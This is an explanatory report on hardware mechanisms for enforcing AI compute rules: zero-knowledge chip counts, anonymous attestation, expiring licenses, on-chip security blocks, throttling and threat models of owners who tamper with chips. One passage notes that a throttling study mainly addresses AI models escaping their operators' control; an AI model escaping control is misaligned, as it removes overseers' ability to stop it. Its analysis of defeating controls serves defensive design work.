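The left-hand equation forces each digit to be 0 or 1. With 990 chips, the difference is 10, or 0000001010 in binary. With 1,200 chips, it is −200, which wraps around to a number far too large for ten binary digits, so the company cannot complete the proof.

The proof should also be the same size regardless of the chip count. If a proof for 990 chips were larger or took longer to arrive than one for 40, the regulator could estimate *n* from that alone. The owner can avoid this by always using 1,000 slots and filling the unused ones with blanks.

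### Counting chips that sign anonymously

This construction hides the chips' public keys, but it needs a computer that collects all the signatures. If the chips report individually instead, each signature identifies its chip, so the regulator could follow that chip from week to week, for example as its owner moves it between clusters.

Direct anonymous attestation prevents this. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) described the method for the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip for computers, and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted it. A chip first proves to an issuer, such as its manufacturer, that it is genuine, and the issuer certifies the chip's secret key without learning it. For each signature, the chip disguises the certificate with fresh random numbers and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a certified key.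 The verifier checks every signature with the same group public key and learns only that some chip in the group produced it.

Full anonymity makes counting chips impossible. If nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip, then 1,200 signatures could come from 1,200 chips or from 600 chips that each signed twice.

The solution is a pseudonym that lasts for one reporting period. When a chip signs, it can include a pseudonym computed from its secret key *s* and a public text called a basename, *b*. *simTPM* (2019), which puts such a security module on a phone's SIM card, gives the formula

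pseudonym = *H*(*b*)ˢ

where *H* turns the basename into a number suitable for this arithmetic. The same chip always gets the same pseudonym from the same basename. With a new basename it gets a pseudonym that nobody can connect to the old one.

As an example with unrealistically small numbers, suppose the arithmetic is modulo 23, and *H* gives 4 for the first week and 9 for the second. A chip with the secret key 3 gets the pseudonym 18 in the first week, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and 16 in the second, because 9³ = 729 leaves a remainder of 16. A chip with the secret key 5 gets 12 and then 8. If 18 appears twice in the first week, the same chip has reported twice, but an observer cannot connect 18 with 16. Real systems use numbers so large that working backward to the secret key is infeasible.

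*Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to stop abusers from flooding a service that collects data anonymously. Each basename combines the current period with a number from 0 to *N* − 1, so a user has only *N* basenames per period and must repeat one to send *N* + 1 messages. For a chip count, *N* would be 1 and the period a week. Duplicates can be found just by comparing pseudonyms, as *Trollthrottle* (2020), a scheme against fake online comments, also shows. In the 2018 paper's tests, the collector processed about 140 messages per second. At that speed, reports from 1,200 chips would take about 9 seconds and reports from 100,000 about 12 minutes.

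Changing a chip's pseudonym more often would protect privacy better, because a pseudonym that never changed would let the regulator track the chip for life. The firmware would also have to reject old or unusual basenames, because a regulator that reused one basename all year could link all the chip's reports from that year.

Pseudonyms hide which chips are reporting, but the regulator can still learn how many there are by counting the pseudonyms. Hiding the number as well requires a zero-knowledge proof with the pseudonyms among its private inputs.

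Anonymity can also hinder enforcement. Nobody can revoke a chip's anonymity under direct anonymous attestation, so if all companies' chips belonged to one group, the regulator might learn that a cluster of 1,200 chips exists without being able to find out who owns it. Giving each owner a separate group would solve this, but Catarineu and colleagues warn that an issuer could secretly create very small groups to identify their members. Members can detect this by repeatedly fetching the group key over an anonymous connection and checking whether it changes.

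Anonymous attestation is also easy to get wrong. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reports severe shortcomings in the TPM 2.0 specification's interfaces for it. The published security proofs were incorrect, and the interfaces exposed a calculation with the chip's secret key, which weakened security. Stolen keys are another problem. According to Brickell and colleagues, a verifier can recognize signatures made with a key that someone has extracted and published, but this doesn't help if the thief keeps the key private.

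### Why a missing report is a better alarm

In the most obvious design, the chips send an alarm when the count passes 1,000, but the owner can block it because the owner controls the cables and the network. Petrie and colleagues note that an owner can likewise block a "stop" signal sent to a chip. A regulator that receives no alarm therefore can't tell whether the company is obeying the rule or blocking the message.

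The encryption scheme in *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) does not remove this weakness. It lets software developers read a value only when at least κ users have sent the same one. Each user encrypts the value and sends it with one share of the secret that unlocks it. The shares are points on a curve of degree κ − 1. It takes κ points to determine the curve, just as it takes two to determine a straight line and three a parabola, and any smaller number reveals nothing about the secret. The server needed only 20 seconds to process a million reports.

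For a limit of 1,000 chips per cluster, the value could be the cluster's identity and κ could be 1,001. The regulator could then decrypt the reports only if more than 1,000 chips sent them. But an owner with 1,200 chips could block 200 of the reports and stay below the threshold. *STAR* also attaches a tag to each report so that the server knows which shares to combine. The regulator could count matching tags to learn the size of every cluster, including those that comply. Davidson and colleagues do not try to keep out fake participants, so each report would still need a signature from a registered chip.

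Requiring regular proof of compliance gives the company a reason to send messages instead of blocking them. The regulator publishes a new label each week, and the company has to return a valid proof that its clusters are within the limit. If the company blocks the message, it misses the deadline and the regulator investigates. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar way to detect tampering, in which each chip frequently sends an "all OK" signal and inspectors look into any chip that misses one.

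This arrangement also gives the owner more control over its data, because the chip does not have to contact anyone by itself. The owner receives the report, can examine it, and is then legally but not technically required to send it on.

However, a proof about Friday afternoon would not cover earlier days, so the company could connect 1,200 chips on Monday and separate them before the deadline. The firmware would therefore have to store the commitment *g* for every cluster the chip has joined since its last report, and the owner would have to supply a proof for each. Petrie and colleagues give a general form for such claims, which is that the use of these devices up to a certain time has always complied with a certain set of rules. The chip would need a reliable clock and a record that the owner cannot erase.

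False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose 100,000 chips each send a daily signal, and one signal in a thousand fails to arrive because of a fault or maintenance. The regulator would have 100 missing signals to explain every day. If each company instead sent one report a week, with a few days' grace, there would be far fewer false alarms.

The law also has to specify how to treat a failure to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation. When the evidence is ambiguous, it proposes first requesting clarification, then escalating to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

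### Accounting for every chip

A company could still file valid proofs for its small clusters and leave out a large one, because proofs about the reported chips cannot show that the company has reported all its chips.

The literature proposes compute accounting, in which the regulator requires an explanation of what every known chip was doing. This replaces the search for a forbidden cluster. Petrie and colleagues describe a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above some limit. The developer provides receipts for all the work in its data centers, then shows that none of it contributed to such a model and that the total adds up to the data centers' full capacity. Idle or offline chips also need receipts, which their guarantee processors could supply.

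A cluster limit can use the same approach. If the registry lists *N* chips for a company, then at any given moment

*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ + *m* = *N*, with every *n*ⱼ ≤ *T*

where *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the sizes of its clusters and *m* is the number of idle chips. A company with 1,200 chips might report clusters of 700 and 450 and 50 idle chips. It could prove the equation in zero knowledge, so that the regulator would not learn the size of either cluster. If all 1,200 chips were in fact working together, the company would have to get honest firmware to sign for clusters that did not exist.

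The rule against counting a chip twice is essential in a full account. Under an upper limit alone, duplicates only hurt the company by raising its count, but here they could hide missing chips. A company with 2,200 registered chips could run 1,200 of them in a secret cluster, and use the other 1,000 to sign once for themselves and again for most of the missing ones. If the company proves each cluster separately, the regulator needs the weekly pseudonyms to check that no chip appears in two proofs.

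The accounting covers only registered chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes undeclared use of known clusters, which accounting can reveal, from clusters that nobody has declared. The accounting would miss smuggled chips, chips sold before the registry existed and chips from a manufacturer that does not take part. Finding them would take inspections, whistleblowers or intelligence work. Someone who wants to break the rule will choose the route least likely to be detected, so even excellent accounting of registered chips adds little if unregistered ones are easy to hide.

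Small violations of both kinds can also add up. A company might leave 600 registered chips out of its account and connect them to 600 unregistered ones. If the regulator tolerates fewer than 1,000 missing chips in each check, neither omission causes concern, but together the chips form a cluster of 1,200. The same paper suggests a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

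A registry reduces the privacy that flexHEG was originally meant to provide. In Dalrymple's first version, chips would enforce the rules themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a list of chip owners and locations.

### The cost of proving a count and the cost of proving AI work

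Nobody appears to have measured how long a proof like the one above would take, so this is a rough estimate. The prover must write the computation as a set of equations, called constraints. Suppose that checking one chip's signature and its path through the registry takes 10,000 constraints, which is plausible for a signature scheme suited to such proofs. A cluster of 1,000 chips would then need 10 million. Xia and colleagues cite a time of 463 seconds on a server processor for committing to and proving a polynomial with 2²⁸, or about 268 million, coefficients. If the time scales in proportion and each constraint counts as one coefficient, the cluster proof would take about 17 seconds. If the chips used ordinary signatures that needed 100 times as many constraints, it would take about half an hour. Either time would be acceptable for a proof produced once a week.

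Proving participation without a zero-knowledge proof can be faster still. *FedPoP* (2025), a system for devices that train a model together, uses signatures that several participants create jointly. A participant can prove in 0.06 seconds that it took part, but the proof does not establish a maximum number of participants.

Proofs of AI work require far more computation. According to the November 2026 survey by Xia and colleagues, proving one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights (a single run of text through the model, here about 2,000 tokens) takes nearly 15 minutes on one GPU. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small add-on to an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU two to four weeks.

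The difference arises partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use exact modular arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, these values and related data take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. A cluster proof avoids these problems because it covers a thousand signatures and none of the chips' calculations.

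Proofs of AI work are getting faster. The survey also lists a commercial system, Attestable, that handles a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens per second on an H100. That is about 20 times as fast per token as the 15-minute proof, but that proof ran on an older chip, and the two systems also differ in their settings and security levels.

Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how well a finished model performs instead of how its developer trained it. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor picks the test texts only after this commitment, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer runs the model on these texts and proves, without revealing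 the weights, that the committed weights produce the stated score.

The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds to generate for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor can check it in under half a second. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed nearly 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. The times for *zkLLMPoT* are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations on synthetic data, not measurements from a complete audit of a real model.

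*zkLLMPoT* does not prove which data, how many training steps or what hardware the developer used. The proof would be the same for a model trained on 1,200 connected chips as for an identical model trained on 1,000. The method could support a rule about what models can do, but it cannot replace a count of chips for enforcing a cluster limit.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) uses another method to reduce the computation needed for evidence about training. Its software records the run with hashes that are quick to compute and produces a public record that a verifier can check. However, the verifier has to assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or modify a protected program that measures the rest of the system. A mathematical proof of training would avoid this kind of trust.

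### False inputs and leaks

A valid proof can rest on a false measurement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptography can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but not that it is raining there. Likewise, a proof about 600 listed chips stays valid even if one of them is compromised and secretly passes data to another 600.

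A report's timing and network address can also leak information. An alert sent the moment a cluster grows too large reveals when a company started a big job, and so does a proof that always arrives just after a cluster forms. Sending every report at a fixed time avoids this. A message that comes directly from a data center shows roughly where the chips are, even if the signature is anonymous. Catarineu and colleagues assume that users have an anonymous network such as Tor, which in their tests delayed 95% of messages by no more than 4 seconds. A company could more easily send all its reports from a single office.

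The verdict itself also reveals information. A missing or failed proof suggests that a company has more than 1,000 chips working together, which competitors and investors would like to know. Repeated verdicts can reveal much more if the regulator can vary the limit. It could ask whether the company has more than 500 chips connected, then more than 250 or 750, halving the range each time. Ten answers would be enough to find any number from 1 to 1,000, so the zero-knowledge proofs would no longer hide the count. The owner's software should therefore produce proofs only for the limit set in the rule.

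## How a chip could be slowed or disabled

A failed or missing report gives the regulator a reason to act, but the company's 1,200 chips keep running in the meantime. A signed "off" command sent to each chip could stop them, but the company could block it, as it could an alarm, by cutting the connection or running the chips in a shielded building with no internet access. Similarly, the owner of a stolen iPhone can lock it remotely, but the lock takes effect only when the phone next connects to a network. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a license that runs out.

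A chip that needs such a license works for a limited time or a limited amount of computation, then stops unless it receives a new one. An authority can turn the chip off by not issuing the next license. Blocking messages no longer helps the owner, because the chip needs them to keep running. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to hold down to keep the train moving.

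The disadvantage is that a chip with a week-long license can run for up to a week after the authority decides to stop it. Shorter licenses stop chips sooner but leave less time to repair a broken connection or correct a mistake before law-abiding owners' chips stop too.

A license can cover all use of a chip or only some uses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG device could require a license for particular kinds of activity, or approval for a single action. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a national regulator or treaty body set a quota of operations for each license and decide whether to renew it based on current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules. The license could arrive over a network or on a storage device. US Representative Bill Foster has planned a bill on chip licensing.

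An expired license can slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version from RAND in which a GPU without a valid license falls to 1% of its normal performance. The company's 1,200 chips would then do about as much work as 12. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, under which Intel sells processors with some features locked and unlocks them for a fee.

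### Licensing through firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that existing chips might support. Each license is a small file with three entries: the ID of the chip it is for, an ID of its own, and the number of clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At a typical speed of 1.8 billion cycles per second (1.8 GHz), it would last

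10¹⁵ / (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 556,000 seconds ≈ 6.4 days

After secure boot, the firmware goes through four steps:

1. It looks for an unused license in the chip's memory, which can hold several so that work need not stop between them.
2. If it finds no valid license, it sends an error message asking for one and performs no computations until one arrives.
3. If it finds a valid license, it permanently records the license's ID and adds the allowed cycles to a usage meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
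4. It subtracts cycles from the meter as the clock runs. At zero it halts the chip and returns to step 1.

A license is valid only if it passes four checks:

- The chip ID in the license matches the chip.
- The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
- The allowance is reasonable, for example not a negative number.
- The signature matches the regulator's public key. The key is part of the firmware, so secure boot prevents the owner from replacing it.

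Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, which is easy to write rules about. Chips also tend to have several clocks, and the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. An owner could make a license last longer by slowing the clock, but the chip would do about the same amount of work before the license ran out. At 0.9 GHz, the example license would last almost 13 days.

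At the rate an H100 could plausibly sustain, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one example license covers about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 450,000 licenses, or four and a half per chip in a month if spread over 100,000 chips. A regulator that issued each chip's licenses one at a time would therefore have four chances to stop the run before it finished.

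Petrie estimates that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He thinks the task is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its GPUs in 2021, because those had to recognize a type of workload and a license meter does not. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has the most important security features the design needs, but it doesn't indicate how much secure memory is free for recording used licenses.

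### Reused and hoarded licenses

Anyone can copy a license file. The chip ID stops the owner from using one license on many chips, and the record of used licenses stops the same chip from accepting it twice. But if the chip keeps that record in ordinary flash memory, the owner can save the memory's contents before using a license and restore them afterward. The chip then has no record of the license and accepts it again. Signing the record would not help, because the restored copy also has a valid signature.

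Petrie suggests recording licenses in eFuses, as rollback protection does with firmware versions. An eFuse is a bit of memory that a chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Each license would use up one bit, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. Over a five-year life, 100 bits would allow a new license every 18 days on average, and 10 bits would allow one every six months. The 6.4-day license in the example would need about 284 bits.

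Restarts make the shortage worse. When a chip loses power, it also loses the unused part of its license, so the next start uses another license and another bit. A chip that restarted once a week would use up 100 bits in less than two years. To keep the unused part of a license through a restart, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot.

A chip without enough secure memory could instead request a license each time it starts. It would generate a request containing a nonce (a value used only once), the owner would forward the request to the regulator, and the regulator would sign it. The nonce prevents old licenses from being reused, so the chip would not need to store a record of them. However, the owner could start the chip only when the regulator's service was available.

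An owner could also hoard genuine, unused licenses in advance and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licenses only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The regulator still has to choose how many licenses a chip may hold at once. A chip that had just started one 6.4-day license and held two more could run for another 19 days.

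The owner might also interfere with the meter, for example by tampering with the wires that carry its signals. Petrie suggests taking several readings and canceling the rest of the license if they do not match. The firmware should also check the meter during operations the chip must perform often, so the owner cannot avoid the check by using the chip in an unusual way. The command that halts the chip is harder to protect. An attacker might disable it, and Petrie notes only that the defense would depend on the manufacturer's implementation.

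### Thousands of switches on one chip

His 2025 design removes this single point of failure. Petrie would place thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block checks licenses by itself:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip sends the nonce out, probably through its owner, to whoever authorizes its use.
3. The authorizer signs the nonce with a private key. The signature is the license.
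4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit, and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

The block is hard to bypass because it also performs essential logic, a small part of the chip's normal work. It might add numbers, or route data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When the block stops, this work stops too, and the chip's results are wrong. An attacker would therefore have to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the logic inside them.

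The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that a whole block needs 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But fitting so many blocks among the chip's other circuits could complicate its physical design.

The scheme would fail if a block repeated a nonce for which the owner already had a license. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Petrie assumes that chip owners would together hold 36 trillion old licenses after five years and puts the chance of a match at about 10⁻²⁵. However, his inputs of 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day give 3.65 trillion licenses, a tenth of his figure, and a chance of about 10⁻²⁶. Both chances are negligible, so the error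 does not affect his conclusion.

Owners cannot stockpile these licenses, because nobody can sign a nonce before the block has generated it. The drawback is that a chip cannot restart on its own, because every block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. After a power cut, the company's 1,200 chips, with 10,000 blocks each, would need 12 million new licenses to resume work. If the connection to the authorizer failed at the same time, they would stay off. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup, but a longer license does not help a chip that has lost power.

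The nonces also create a privacy problem. A chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data for each round of licenses, which Petrie acknowledges may worry owners, especially those who keep their data centers disconnected from outside networks. As with signatures, a malicious design could hide secrets in that data. With two rounds a day, 1,200 chips would send out 24 megabytes a day, so leaking a 200-gigabyte model would take about 23 years, but an encryption key would fit in two nonces.

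Petrie would put several kinds of blocks on each chip so that one flaw could not unlock them all. Some would use a counter in one-time memory instead of a random nonce, and about 2,000 bits would cover daily licenses for five years. Others would share a secret key with the authorizer, in case quantum computers break the usual signatures.

The simplest kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block, and the authorizer keeps a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 of them, and a valid license must list their values. After 100 licenses, an attacker who had recorded them all would have at most 5,000 of the bits, or about 25 of any 50 requested. Petrie calculates that guessing the other 25 would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one per second. That estimate is too optimistic if the block issues a new nonce after each wrong guess, because some nonces will specify mostly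 bits the attacker already has. The attacker then has about a 3/4 chance of getting each bit right and a (3/4)⁵⁰ chance of getting all 50, so the attack takes 1.8 million attempts on average, or three weeks. Requiring more bits per license would lengthen the attack but use up the secret faster.

### Stopping every chip at once

Petrie's licenses are for individual chips or blocks, so an authority can stop one owner's chips without stopping another's. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a switch deliberately designed not to allow such selective shutdowns. It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years if AI became dangerous, giving people more time to prepare. He argued that the switch would do developers little harm until it was used.

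Under his proposal, each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if three major international bodies each provide a signature every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. Any one of them could cause a pause by refusing to sign.

The three signatures would not name a device, so the bodies could not authorize one machine without producing signatures that every other machine could use. They might still try to pass the signatures secretly to a favored company or army. To prevent this, the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record from which anyone could copy them.

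Buterin prefers this to a law ordering owners to shut down, because governments could easily exempt their own militaries from such a law. He also sees the inconvenience of going online once a week as an advantage, since it would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

Because the switch applies to every chip, the three bodies could not use it to stop one company with 1,200 connected chips without stopping everyone else too. It could at most work alongside a cluster limit, with firmware that requires both the weekly signatures and a count of no more than 1,000 connected chips.

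Buterin describes the scheme only briefly and does not explain how a chip would distinguish this week's signatures from old ones. The chips could not each supply their own nonce if one message has to work for all of them. If the bodies instead numbered the weeks and each chip accepted each number only once, an owner could still leave some chips switched off for a year, collect 52 sets of signatures, and use them to run those chips for 52 weeks during a pause. To prevent this, each chip would need a trustworthy clock that keeps running without outside power.

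A pause also could not reach 90% of the world's computing power until 90% of it contained the trusted chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware takes 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace old hardware in frontier development, which suggests a long wait. Buterin calls the idea an imperfect stopgap, since a laptop five years from now may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. He would turn to it only if he were convinced that legal liability for AI harms was too weak.

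### Slowing a chip gradually

A chip could be slowed instead of stopped completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University (July 2026), examines how a GPU could slow AI work in steps while other programs continue. The paper is mainly about AI models that escape their operators' control, but the same circuits could also slow a chip when a rule is broken.

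They used AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, to model Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They simulated inference, which means running a trained model, using workloads with the dimensions of the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's prompt all at once, and speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

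The researchers tried reducing ten resources in the chip's memory system, down to one-eighth of normal, and selected four controls. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by all the chip's cores. The fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller store inside each core. The table gives the loss of speed at the strongest setting and the number of added flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

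| Control | How it works | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay | Holds each request for extra cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 response rate | Limits how often the cache sends data | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory access | Lets fewer sections of the memory work at once | 63% | 17% | 0 |

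About 10,000 flip-flops are a negligible addition to a chip with billions of transistors. The designs also build on mechanisms that engineers already understand, such as Intel processors' ability to reserve parts of a cache for particular programs. But no single control strongly affects both reading prompts and writing answers. A chip with only the added cache delay would write answers at a fifth of its normal speed but still read prompts at 97% of normal speed, so slowing a chatbot in both phases would take at least two controls.

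The controls change setting in a single cycle, and in the prefill tests the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 GHz they take 57 microseconds. Either delay is negligible compared with a license that lasts for days.

Ma and colleagues also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific calculations and graphics. The memory controls slowed these far less than the AI work, except that restricting shared memory hurt the performance of one numerical simulation. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. Lowering clock speeds was also effective, cutting prefill performance by up to 87%, but it was less selective.

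The study did not test training. Training, like prefill, multiplies large matrices, so the controls that slow prefill are the most likely to slow training. But the study simulated only one GPU, and the chips in a training cluster spend part of their time exchanging data with each other. If a run spends half its time waiting for the network, slowing the calculations may slow the run less than the table suggests.

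The researchers also did not simulate any trigger, including one based on cluster size. They leave detection to others and require only that the chip check a trigger's authenticity cryptographically. This prevents forged commands, but an owner could still block a genuine command to slow down. A throttle would therefore need to be reversed in the same way as an off-switch, so that the chip runs slowly by default and a current license allows full speed.

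### Connecting the response to the count

Neither Petrie's two designs nor Buterin's takes the number of connected chips into account. The easiest way to add it would be to have people at the regulator issue new licenses only to companies that had sent a valid weekly proof that their clusters were within the limit. A company with 1,200 connected chips could not produce the proof, and its chips would stop as their licenses ran out. This would work with Petrie's 2024 licenses as they are, because the count never has to reach the usage meter. But it would be slow, because a company that formed the cluster just after one report and received new licenses just before the next could run it for nearly two weeks.

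The firmware could react much faster if it emptied the meter as soon as it counted more than 1,000 chips, but then nobody would check the count before the chips stopped.

Petrie and colleagues' licenses for particular actions would affect fewer owners. The guarantee processors would need a license before exchanging keys, as with the approval certificates for encrypted clusters, but only for clusters of more than 1,000 chips. The company could still use its 1,200 chips in two smaller groups. The license requirement would prevent a violation rather than punish it, so no work in progress would be lost.

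A gradual throttle could remove the benefit of the extra chips. If the limit is *T* and the cluster has *n* chips, each chip would run at this share of its full speed:

speed = *T* / *n*

With 1,200 chips and a limit of 1,000, each chip would run at 83% of full speed (1,000 divided by 1,200), giving the cluster about the computing power of 1,000 chips. An 80% slowdown, the most that any of the four Princeton controls achieved, could hold a cluster of up to 5,000 chips to that limit. RAND's fallback to 1% could do the same for up to 100,000. This formula leaves the company no worse off than if it had obeyed, apart from the cost of the extra chips, so it has little reason to disconnect them. If the chips ran at half speed instead, all 1,200 would have the computing power of only 600, and the company would gain by removing 200.

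None of these responses can be more reliable than the count of connected chips. Petrie's security blocks would make an off-switch very hard to defeat, but they do not measure how many chips are connected. If they relied on a number from the firmware, an attacker could leave the 10,000 blocks alone and falsify that number instead.

### The cost of a false trigger

An error would be most disruptive during training, because the chips wait for each other. If one chip in a group of 1,000 halts, the other 999 soon have to stop too, unless the software can continue without it. If one chip slows to a fifth of its speed, the whole run may slow about as much.

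Even rare errors matter in large clusters, because one stopped chip can interrupt a whole training run. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of stopping by mistake, independently of the others. A run on 1,000 chips would be interrupted about once every 100 days. A run on 100,000 chips would have a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once on any given day. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they would lose only the work since the last copy, plus the time until the chips ran again.

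That time depends on how quickly the owner can get a new license. In his 2024 design, Petrie suggests that owners could apply by email or through a website, so an obvious mistake might take only hours to correct. If the regulator investigated for three days first, 1,000 idle chips would lose 72,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $144,000, or $14.4 million for 100,000 chips. Customers who relied on the chips for a service would also have losses.

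Some errors would affect many owners at once. A bug in the counting firmware could stop every chip with that version, and a failure of the licensing service would stop chips everywhere as their licenses ran out. In the worst case, an attacker would destroy every copy of the signing keys. Chips with Petrie's security blocks would then stop permanently, because the matching public keys are part of the circuit. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Under the 2024 design, the manufacturer could recover by issuing firmware with a new public key.

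The blocks could also fail. If 1,000 chips each had 10,000 blocks, a failure rate of one block in a million per year would disable about 10 chips a year. Petrie expects the testing methods that chipmakers use for other circuits to keep this risk low.

Slowing a chip would usually do less damage than halting it, since a chatbot at half speed can still answer its users. Cutting power to a whole data center would do more damage, because it would also shut down any important non-AI computing there. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against housing such computing with AI chips. They list unplugging a data center as an emergency measure that outsiders could verify from its electricity use or perhaps by thermal imaging. Operators could instead unplug only certain chips or servers, with cameras or inspectors to confirm it.

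All these measures are reversible as long as the keys survive, unlike an enclosure that destroys the chip when opened. The owner therefore loses time but no hardware after a false trigger. The regulator could reduce the lost time by letting each chip hold a spare license for the owner to use while disputing a decision. With 6.4-day licenses, however, a company that really had connected 1,200 chips could use the spares to run them for almost another week.

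## How the firmware and its keys are protected

A company with 1,200 connected chips could defeat a limit of 1,000 by corrupting what its chips measure, sign or remember. A count, a report or a license is reliable only if four conditions hold:

- The chip runs genuine firmware. Altered firmware could count 1,200 chips and report 1,000.
- The meters are honest. Genuine firmware will sign a false number if the circuit that counts connections feeds it one.
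- The signing key stays secret. Anyone with a copy can write reports without the chip.
- Nobody can turn back the counters. Otherwise the owner could bring back old firmware, a used license or an empty log of past clusters.

Most chip security protects users from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that with this firmware, the user may be the attacker and has physical access to the chip.

### The attackers

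The weakest attacker the designs consider is a chip owner who attacks through software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects ordinary companies to use mostly software attacks, such as modifying firmware where secure boot is weak or exploiting mistakes in the license check. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees in cheating, since others might report it, although dozens of people at Volkswagen took part in falsifying emissions tests.

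Petrie designed his off-switch mainly to stop a secret project that has a budget of $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. His more ambitious goal is to stop a state that possesses the chips, may have helped to make them, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

According to Petrie and Aarne, a state that secretly breaks a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists to the task but would still have to fool inspectors and foreign intelligence services. One that breaks it openly could assign thousands and would not care about broken seals.

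| Design | Owner with software access | Secret billion-dollar project | State with physical possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing through firmware | Should be difficult to defeat if the chip has secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory | Vulnerable to physical attacks, but these may be hard to repeat on thousands of chips | Makes no claim |
| Embedded security blocks | Should stop it | Main target of the design | Stated ambition |
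| flexHEG with a tamper-evident enclosure | Should stop it | Inspectors should notice tampering on a large scale | Deters only a state that wants to avoid being caught |
| flexHEG with a tamper-responsive enclosure | Should stop it | Opening the enclosure erases keys or destroys the chip | Intended to stop it, but today's enclosures probably would not |

### Why cost per chip matters

None of these designs has to make every single chip unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne's standard is that breaking the rules should cost most actors more than they gain. The cost depends on how many chips the attacker needs. A rough formula for unlocking *n* chips is

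cost = *F* + *n* × [*c* + (1 − *p*)*v*] / *p*

where *F* is the one-time cost of developing the attack, *c* is the cost of each attempt, *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *v* is the value of a chip that a failed attempt ruins.

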